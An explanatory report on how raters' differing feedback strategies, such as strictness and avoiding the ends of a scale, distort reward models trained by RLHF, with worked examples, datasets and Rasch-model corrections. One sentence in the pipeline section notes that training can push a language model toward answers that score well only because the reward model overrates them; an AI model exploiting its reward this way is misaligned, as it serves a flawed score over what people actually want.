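# Raters with different feedback strategies pooled into one reward model

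## From many raters' judgments to one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgments and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which replaces a human judgment during training. This report calls the people who supply the judgments raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers. Sometimes a language model does the rating instead.

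Raters differ both in what they like and in how they report it. One gives low scores to nearly everything, while another deducts points for mistakes and gives no credit for anything else. A feedback strategy is the rule, often unconscious, that a rater uses to turn an opinion of a response into a score, a choice or no feedback at all. Two raters with the same opinion but different strategies produce different data, and the standard way of fitting a reward model does not account for the difference.

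### The pipeline

The usual point of reference is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. Models trained this way then produced several responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a contractor who ranked nine responses supplied 36 comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, it used the reward model to score the language model's answers to prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

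Developers usually build the reward model itself out of a language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the aim of the final training step as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, training can push the language model toward responses that score well only because the reward model overrates them. The penalty limits the damage but does not correct the reward, so distortions caused by raters' habits can still affect the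 finished system.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known method for doing this, fits the language model directly to the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues show, it assumes the same model of how people choose, so differing raters cause the same problem.

Raters can also judge responses without comparing them. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, raters scored each response separately on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) later released raters' comparisons of the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. These ranged from "slightly better" to "much better", and raters could not call a tie.

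### Squared error on scores

A loss is a measure of misfit that training makes as small as possible. For scores the common choice is squared error. Let s_ij be the score that rater j gives to response i, and r_i the reward model's number for that response:

L = Σ_i Σ_j (s_ij − r_i)²

The score carries an index for the rater and the reward does not. If n raters score response i and their mean score is m_i, the sum over raters splits into two parts:

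Σ_j (s_ij − r_i)² = n(m_i − r_i)² + Σ_j (s_ij − m_i)²

The second part contains all the differences between raters, but it does not contain r_i, so training cannot change it. The remaining part pulls r_i toward the mean, and any set of scores with the same mean has the same effect, regardless of who gave them.

In practice, researchers often drop the rater index before fitting the reward model. Following HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues first averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and rounded the result.

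### The Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons

For comparisons nearly everyone starts from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that raters choose the first response 73% of the time. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same prediction. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their overall level, which is why OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

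The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a rater in fact made, summed over all comparisons:

L = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example, a rater who picks the first response adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the second adds −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss. Again, the formula has no term for the person who chose.

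Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write out the step at which the rater drops out. They begin with a separate utility for every annotator, and so with a separate probability P_j that annotator j prefers the first response. Then they average these into a pooled win probability p = (1/n) Σ_j P_j. The pooled loss for a pair of responses contains p and no individual P_j:

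−p log σ(r_1 − r_2) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(r_1 − r_2))

For a pair taken alone, the loss is smallest when r_1 − r_2 = log(p/(1 − p)). If three of four raters choose the first response, p is 0.75 and the fitted difference is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The difference is the same whichever rater dissented, and whether the dissenter disliked the response, misread it or was following a private rule.

Both losses remain in use. When Wang and colleagues compared them on matched data, the model trained with squared error on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, and the one trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5. A Bradley–Terry version that gave strong preferences more weight reached 92.7, and their best model, which combined scores and comparisons, reached 94.1. On the same two datasets, *A Systematic Analysis of Base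 Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a large advantage for squared error. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses the comparison-based loss, on preference data that it describes as noisy and often produced by language models acting as judges.

### What pooling takes for granted

Pooling means fitting one reward model to everyone's judgments without regard to who gave them. In the notation used above, the standard objective "drops the annotator index j", as Raj (2026) writes in *PEBS*. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so the probabilities for a given comparison are the same whoever makes it.

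That assumption bundles two things together. Write a rater's score as

s_ij = g_j(u_j(i)) + error

where u_j(i) is how good rater j thinks response i is, and g_j is the mechanism that turns this opinion into a number. Pooling treats both u_j and g_j as common to all raters. Much of the criticism of pooling concerns u_j: people want different things from an AI system, and an average of their wishes may suit nobody. The narrower question is what happens when u_j is the same u for everyone and only g_j varies.

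*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives one formal version of this case. In its model, all raters share a single reward, but each rater's choice depends on that reward multiplied by a factor that varies with the rater's circumstances. If the factor is 1 for every rater, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The factor plays the same role as what other authors call a rationality parameter, β_j, which expresses how reliably rater j picks the better response.

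The assumption that raters share values is strong, and on questions like abortion it is surely false. It is more plausible where one response is plainly better than another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are otherwise sceptical of what raters' answers mean, but they grant that many such tasks plausibly meet the conditions for valid measurement. Under those conditions, they argue, disagreement is mostly random error and aggregation recovers the signal. This argument fails when raters use different feedback strategies, because a strict rater's low marks are not random and collecting more of them does not average them out.

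### Four raters, three answers

Suppose four raters judge three answers to the same question on a scale from 0 to 10. Answer A is correct and well explained, B is correct but bare, and C contains two errors. All four raters hold the same opinion, u, which is 9 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C.

Ana is strict and scores every answer two points below what she thinks it is worth on the common scale. Ben marks only errors, starting from 10 and taking off three points for each one. Chloe avoids the ends of the scale by halving each answer's distance from the midpoint, 5. Dev compares each answer with the one he read just before, giving 5 if they are equally good and adding or subtracting any difference in quality. He read the answers in the order C, B, A, right after an answer of quality 8 to another question.

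| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality u | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Ana (strict) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben (marks only errors) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Chloe (avoids the ends) | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev (scores against the previous answer) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | 7.75 | 7.5 | 2.25 |

The last row shows the scores that minimize squared error. Every rater thinks A is two points better than B, but in that row A leads by a quarter of a point.

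Turning the scores into comparisons only partly helps. Ana and Chloe scored A highest, Ben gave a tie, and Dev scored B highest, but all four would name A if asked directly which answer was better. If Dev had read the answers in the opposite order, he would have scored them 6, 3 and 1, which would also have put A first.

### Why agreement statistics do not settle the matter

Researchers who collect judgments usually report how often their raters agree. The simplest statistic is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance agreement and is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance alone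 would give 50%, kappa is about 0.45. Weighted versions of kappa penalize large differences more than small ones, and correlations measure whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. The choice of statistic matters. Ana and Chloe give the same score to only one answer in three, but the correlation between their scores is 1 because each row is a straight-line function of u.

An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. Low agreement can come from strategies like those of the four raters, but also from carelessness, a vague prompt, raters who have no opinion and answer anyway, or a real conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly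 and were trying to be consistent. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which tries to sort disagreements by cause, reports diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref.

High agreement can also mislead, because researchers can raise it by removing dissent. In the data of Wang and colleagues, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgments per pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with an average near zero. It is less clear whether such pruning improves the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help, though the loss of training data may be part of the reason.

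### Who said what in the public datasets

A researcher trying to separate raters' strategies needs at least to know which judgments came from the same person. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urged dataset developers to publish each annotator's labels separately, preferably anonymized. Since then, only some developers have done so.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does what the appeal asked for. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to converse with language models and rate the responses on a slider. The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the rater. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Two people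 also rarely judged the same response, because participants wrote their own prompts and the models answered live, and the identifiers cannot make up for this.

MultiPref includes annotator identifiers and four judgments of each pair, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that also keeps individual preferences and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated. The paper classifies two widely used older datasets, Anthropic's HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, as aggregated preferences. HH had 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of its preferences.

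HelpSteer2 falls in between, with several judgments per response but no record of who made each one. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate each annotator's reliability by using a judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for the person. They found systematic differences between positions in average score and in the gaps between paired scores. They do not claim to have identified the annotators, and the first judgments of two different responses may have come from different people.

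## How a feedback strategy differs from a value, an error and a missing opinion

A rater may give an answer a low score because their feedback strategy is to mark everything low. They may also do so because they dislike the answer, misread it, or have no view of it, and none of these is a feedback strategy.

### The definition

In the formula s_ij = g_j(u_j(i)) + error, the strategy is g_j. Two of the four raters described above need a fuller version, because Ben's score depends on the number of errors and Dev's on the previous answer:

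s_ij = g_j(u_j(i), c_ij) + error

Here c_ij stands for anything else that affects the report, such as features of the response, the topic or another response on the screen. If the judgment is a choice between two responses, g_j takes the rater's opinions of both as input. If raters may skip items, g_j can also output no report.

A rule of this kind counts as a feedback strategy if it changes what the rater reports but not what they think, and if the rater applies it consistently and did not adopt it to sway the result.

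An experiment shows that people's feedback strategies can change while their values stay fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple driving game that scored −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. They could reasonably prefer the path that collected more points or the path that strayed less from the best possible play, and these two rules sometimes favour different paths. Some participants saw each path's points total, some saw its distance from best play, and some saw neither. Each display moved people's choices toward the matching rule, although the value of a coin or a move was the same for everyone. Training people in either rule also shifted their choices, but only the simpler points rule carried over when they judged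 a different game. The researchers could hold values fixed because they had supplied them, which nobody can do when raters judge a chatbot.

### Five other reasons for a different judgment

Raters with different values hold different opinions of the same response. One wants a chatbot to discuss drug doses frankly while another wants it to refuse, and both may report their opinions accurately.

Random error changes from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue. A strategy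 is a stable tendency, but so are expertise and ideological bias, so a stable difference between two raters could be any of these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state may also shift labels systematically for a while, which would be neither random error nor a lasting strategy.

Asking people to check their work removes some errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and later reviewed them. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own labels and to 0.69 after they also checked each other's. But a strict rater who reviewed a low score would probably stand by it.

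Raters may also interpret a word like "helpful" differently. They then judge different qualities, and each may judge accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychometrics, and recommend rewriting the question.

Sometimes a rater has no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters, too, often answer to be cooperative.

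Finally, a rater may misreport on purpose. Game theorists call this strategic behaviour, a confusing term here because a feedback strategy is a habit rather than a deliberate scheme. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the trained system arbitrarily worse. In the paper's example, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Pooling can encourage such exaggeration because it resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that voters can manipulate in the same way.

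People change their behaviour when they know that an AI is learning from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants accept or reject proposed splits of small sums of money. Those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the five experiments, the change persisted after participants learned that their decisions no longer trained an AI.

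### A test: choosing the final system

Suppose two raters who gave different ratings could try two finished AI systems for as long as they liked, with every error pointed out to them, and then choose which one the public would get. If they chose the same one, the difference in their ratings did not come from their values.

| Why two raters differ | Would each repeat the judgment? | Would they disagree about the final system? |
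|---|---|---|
| Feedback strategy | Yes, in the same circumstances | No |
| Values | Yes | Yes |
| Random error | Often not | No |
| Different reading of the instruction | Yes | Not if they want the same things |
| No opinion | Often not | Neither has a settled choice |
| Deliberate misreporting | Yes, while the motive lasts | Usually, since that is the motive |

A feedback strategy is hardest to distinguish from a different reading of the instruction. Explaining what the question meant should remove a difference in reading, but a strict rater may understand the question perfectly and still be strict.

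Experiments by Treiman and colleagues complicate the test because they suggest that people choose differently when they know they are training an AI. A direct choice of system may therefore express a different opinion from an ordinary rating, but it is still the better guide to what a rater wants from the system. The test is a thought experiment, and whether any data can replace it is a separate problem.

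### Three hard cases

A rater might give the lowest mark to any answer with a factual error, however good the rest is. To find out why, one could ask him and his colleagues to choose between two systems. Given 100 questions, the first makes one error but leaves 20 questions unanswered, and the second answers all of them with three errors. If he chooses the first and his colleagues choose the second, he values accuracy more than they do. If he also chooses the second, his harshness was a strategy, perhaps because errors are the easiest thing to point to. His harshness may also be part value and part strategy. One could then ask how many extra errors he would accept in return for the 20 missing answers, compare the weight this implies he puts on errors with the weight implied by his ratings, and attribute the difference to strategy and the rest to value.

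A rater who refuses on principle to give top marks is easier to classify. Her 9 means what another rater's 10 means, and both would choose the same system, so she differs only in strategy. Her principle would be a value only if it also affected which system she chose, for instance if she thought no machine deserved full trust and so wanted one that hedged more. Even as a pure strategy, it can lose information, because she may give a 9 to both an excellent answer and a very good one.

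The rater who is harsher on medical answers is the hardest to classify, because there are at least three explanations. She may want more caution where mistakes can injure people, which is a value and would show in her choice of system. She may be a nurse who notices errors that others miss. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and the one with medical expertise accepts it both times while the other rejects it both times. Explaining the facts should end such a disagreement, which is why the test has every error pointed out. Finally, she may take two points off every medical answer, which is a strategy tied to a topic. All three may be true of one person, and her scores alone would not show how much each contributes.

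### What consistency checks can detect

Ghafouri and colleagues mainly worry about raters who have no opinion. They sort responses into four types by how much each reveals about the rater's values:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries a weak signal.
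- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, and calls for a better task or better screening.
- A genuine preference is fit for training, if necessary with methods that allow for differing values.

The diagnostics test whether a rater's judgment stays the same when the time, wording or order changes, and whether judgments of related items are consistent with each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first diagnostic to PRISM, a dataset of live conversations rated from 1 to 100. Among pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 of 683, or 19.9%, had scores at least 15 points apart. The share was about 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs. In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. They classed 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but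 unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

These shares describe only ratings that already conflicted, and they depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges could support a preference. A feedback strategy could also produce this pattern. For example, Dev, who scores each answer against the one before, would give identical greetings different scores on different days.

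The second diagnostic used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, using their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases the annotator rated the other one clearly more harmful. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

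They also computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many scores drawn at random from the same rater

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater treats similar prompts alike, but the ratio can't detect a consistent strategy that only shifts or rescales the scores. If a rater's score is b_j + a_j·u, the offset b_j doesn't affect either variance, and the slope a_j multiplies both by a_j², which cancels. A strict rater like Ana and a rater like Chloe, who avoids the ends of the scale, therefore get the same ratio as someone with neither habit.

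Other strategies distort the ratio. A rater who is harsher on one theme can look more consistent, because the harshness doesn't change the variance within that theme and may increase the variance across all the scores. Dev's habit adds variation within themes, so he would look more like someone with no opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks don't detect a rater who reads the criteria differently but applies that reading consistently. A steady strategy would also go undetected and be mistaken for a genuine preference. A developer might then build a personalized reward model around a scoring habit.

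The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments. The upper limit of the scale could explain part of this, because a severe rater who gives 100 to every prompt in a dangerous theme has no variance in those scores and looks perfectly consistent.

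The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. If their consistency measure partly selects for severe raters, filtering would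 also make the reward model stricter.

Li and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement in the same dataset partly to values. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. But their trait model had no separate term for each rater's severity, so a group that used higher numbers would look like a group that saw more harm. They also found that some traits mattered more for particular content. Political affiliation, for example, changed how much child harm counted. Uniform severity cannot easily explain that, although the effects were small.

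### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read sample responses from both datasets and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
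| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

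A case can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The researchers concluded that individual tastes cause most disagreements, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of them.

These categories describe how the responses differ, so they don't settle how the raters differ. Two people may disagree about a long answer because one likes detail, or because one takes off points for errors, which a long answer has more of, while the other adds points for strengths. Scale use also affects which cases count as diverging. In HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences from separate scores, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant, and left out cases with only slight preferences. A rater who stays in the middle of the scale rarely produces a two-point gap.

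The same 2024 study tested what reward models learn from such data. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 0.786 where raters agreed and 0.798 where they diverged. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.669 and 0.663, which were still almost equal. The size of the reward difference therefore did not indicate whether raters had disagreed. Models that predicted a spread of rewards for each response were somewhat better at finding the divided cases. The best scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But one still cannot tell from a wide spread whether the raters differ in taste or in how they score.

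### When a strategy is a nuisance

Whether a developer should correct for a rater's feedback strategy depends on why the rater's judgment counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence role, they help establish a fact about the world or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, their decision counts because they represent the public.

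OpenAI said that it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences, which treats raters as an extension of the designers. A rater's strategy is then a nuisance when it departs from what the designers would have done, and they may retrain or overrule a strict rater. But if the designers want raters to mark only errors, Ben's rule is correct.

When raters supply evidence about facts, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, a severe rater's scores are too low by a consistent amount, and they are useful once someone knows that amount. Evidence about a community's standards is less simple. Coyne argues that for a question like offensiveness, developers should keep the share of people who say yes and not just the majority answer. That share depends on how bad something must be before each person calls it offensive. People who are equally bothered by a word may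 answer differently because some reserve "offensive" for extreme cases. This is a difference in reporting, but it is part of the answer if the developer wants to know what the community calls offensive.

Correcting for a rater's strategy is hardest to justify when the rater has authority as a representative, because a developer who rescales the scores changes that person's vote without asking them. Leaving the scores alone is not neutral either, since a rater who uses the whole scale moves the average more than one who stays near the middle. Asking raters to choose directly between responses would avoid some of this, because severity and scale use matter less in that format.

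Many instructions leave the raters' role unclear. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. He recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each. He favours the evidence role for medication doses and the authority role for political controversies. A developer who followed this advice might adjust a strict rater's scores on doses, but would need the public's agreement to adjust the same rater's scores on a controversy.

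## Strict and lenient raters, and unequal use of the scale

Ana is a severe rater who takes two points off every answer, so adding two points to each of her scores corrects them. Chloe differs from other raters in how she uses the scale. She keeps her scores near the middle, and no fixed number of points would correct them all. Severity and scale use therefore need separate numbers.

### Offset and slope

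The simplest description of both habits is a straight line:

s_ij = a_j·u_i + b_j + error

Again, u_i is the shared quality of response i. The slope a_j is how many points rater j's score rises when quality rises by one point, and the offset b_j moves all of that rater's scores up or down. Ana has a slope of 1 and an offset of −2. Chloe's score is 5 + 0.5(u − 5), or 0.5u + 2.5, so her slope is 0.5 and her offset is 2.5.

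Chloe is strict about some answers even though her offset is positive. She gives 7 to answer A, which is worth 9, but 4 to answer C, which is worth 3. When slopes differ, a rater can be strict about good responses and lenient about bad ones, so we can call a rater strict or lenient only at a given quality. At the average quality of the three answers, 6.33, Chloe scores 0.67 points too low and Ana two points too low.

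Offsets do the most harm when raters score different responses. Suppose only Ana scores an answer worth 8, and only a rater without an offset scores another worth 7. Ana gives the first a 6 and the other rater gives the second a 7, so the worse answer gets the higher score.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A straight line can predict scores beyond the ends of the scale. It predicts that Ana will give −1 to an answer worth 1, but she can't go below 0. Most scales also allow only whole numbers, and raters may find it harder to go from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4. Researchers in educational testing, who have long had to compare marks from different examiners, therefore model the probability of each possible score.

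Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which a person's chance of answering a test question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A facet is anything that helps to determine the score, such as the response, the criterion or the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the model to the outputs of AI systems. With u_i for quality, its basic form is

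log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = u_i − δ_d − ρ_j − τ_k

The left side compares two neighbouring scores. It is positive when k is the more likely of the two and negative when k − 1 is. The four terms on the right are:

- u_i, the quality of response i.
- δ_d, the difficulty of criterion d. If raters give high marks for coherence more readily than for coverage, coverage has the higher difficulty.
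- ρ_j, the severity of rater j. It does the work of the offset b_j with the sign reversed, so a strict rater has a high ρ_j.
- τ_k, the threshold for score k, which expresses how hard it is to get k rather than k − 1.

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.72.

This example uses a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a criterion of difficulty 0 and a response of quality 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, quality minus severity is 2. Subtracting each threshold gives log-odds of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for the four steps up the scale. Adding these from the bottom gives totals of 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 for scores 1 to 5. Each score's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total, and these exponentials are about 1, 33, 403, 1,808 and 2,981. For a strict rater with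 a severity of 1, quality minus severity is 0 and the totals are 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Probability of score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater (severity −1) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 4.48 |
| Strict rater (severity 1) | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |

Both raters have the same opinion of the response, but the lenient rater gives it the top score more than half the time and the strict rater about one time in 18. Their averages differ by 1.48 points. For a much better response, of quality 3, the averages are 4.92 and 4.48, and the gap shrinks to 0.44 because the lenient rater's average is already close to the top of the scale. The same difference in severity, measured in logits, therefore produces different gaps in points, and adding the same amount to all of a strict rater's scores would overcorrect the high ones.

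The formula depends only on differences, so if every response were one logit better and every rater one logit stricter, all the probabilities would stay the same. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity*, a short guide to the method, describes the usual choice, centring every facet at zero except the people being examined. A rater's severity is then relative to the other raters in the same analysis. Comparing raters also requires linkage, meaning overlap in what they judge. Without it, analysts can't tell whether a rater with low scores is strict or had poor responses to judge.

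### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

The formula above gives all raters the same thresholds, so they differ only in severity. To describe a rater like Chloe, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish replace τ_k with τ_jk and estimate a separate set of thresholds for each rater. A rater with widely spaced thresholds is less likely to give the highest or lowest scores.

Suppose a third rater is as lenient as the first, with a severity of −1, but has thresholds three times as far apart, at −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. For the response of quality 1, this rater gives a 3 in 36% of cases, a 4 in 59% and a 5 in 5%. The average is 3.67, which could make the rater look strict. But for a response of quality −3, the third rater's average is 2.33, higher than the first rater's 1.52. From the worse response to the better one, the first rater's average rises by 2.96 points and the third's by 1.34, so wide thresholds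 have much the same effect as a small slope.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this tendency, which they call centrality, by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. A large value indicates a rater who stays in the middle and a small one a rater who favours the extremes. (One sentence of their paper has the spacing the other way round, but the measure agrees with the formula.)

Separate thresholds still leave all raters equally consistent, which Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider unrealistic. The generalized versions of the model that they build on multiply the whole right-hand side by a slope, here written φ_j:

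log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = φ_j(u_i − δ_d − ρ_j − τ_jk)

A low φ_j also makes a rater's average score respond less to quality, but it does so by scattering the individual scores. If the first rater had a φ_j of one third, the response of quality 1 would still get a 5 38% of the time, but it would also get a 1 or a 2 11% of the time. The third rater gives it a 3 or a 4 94% of the time. Someone who looked only at how far average scores move could confuse a cautious rater with a careless one, although the cautious rater's scores carry much more information.

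Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater's severity vary from one subject to the next. An examiner may be hard on one candidate and easy on another, which a single offset for that examiner can't capture. This variation is large when managers rate one another.

### How much of a score comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) report the figure people in this field most often repeat, in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*. They analysed two samples, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers, in which each manager was rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. What they call idiosyncratic rater effects accounted for 62% of the variance in the ratings in one sample and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance, general and specific together, accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

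These figures include more than severity, so they don't show that severity makes up more than half of a rating. Hoffman (2010) explains in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* that researchers find an idiosyncratic rater effect wherever one rater's scores vary together but do not vary with other raters' scores. A boss who gives everyone high marks produces this pattern. So does a boss who likes one manager and therefore rates that manager highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

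Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues point out that the type of factor analysis Scullen and colleagues used can give misleading results when many influences overlap. Estimates of the rater's share range from 25% to 62% in the studies they review.

In a later analysis, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues examined ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer by 244 supervisors, some of whom rated more than one manager. Severity, meaning differences between supervisors in how high they scored overall, accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. Differences in how supervisors saw particular managers accounted for another 26% to 34%.

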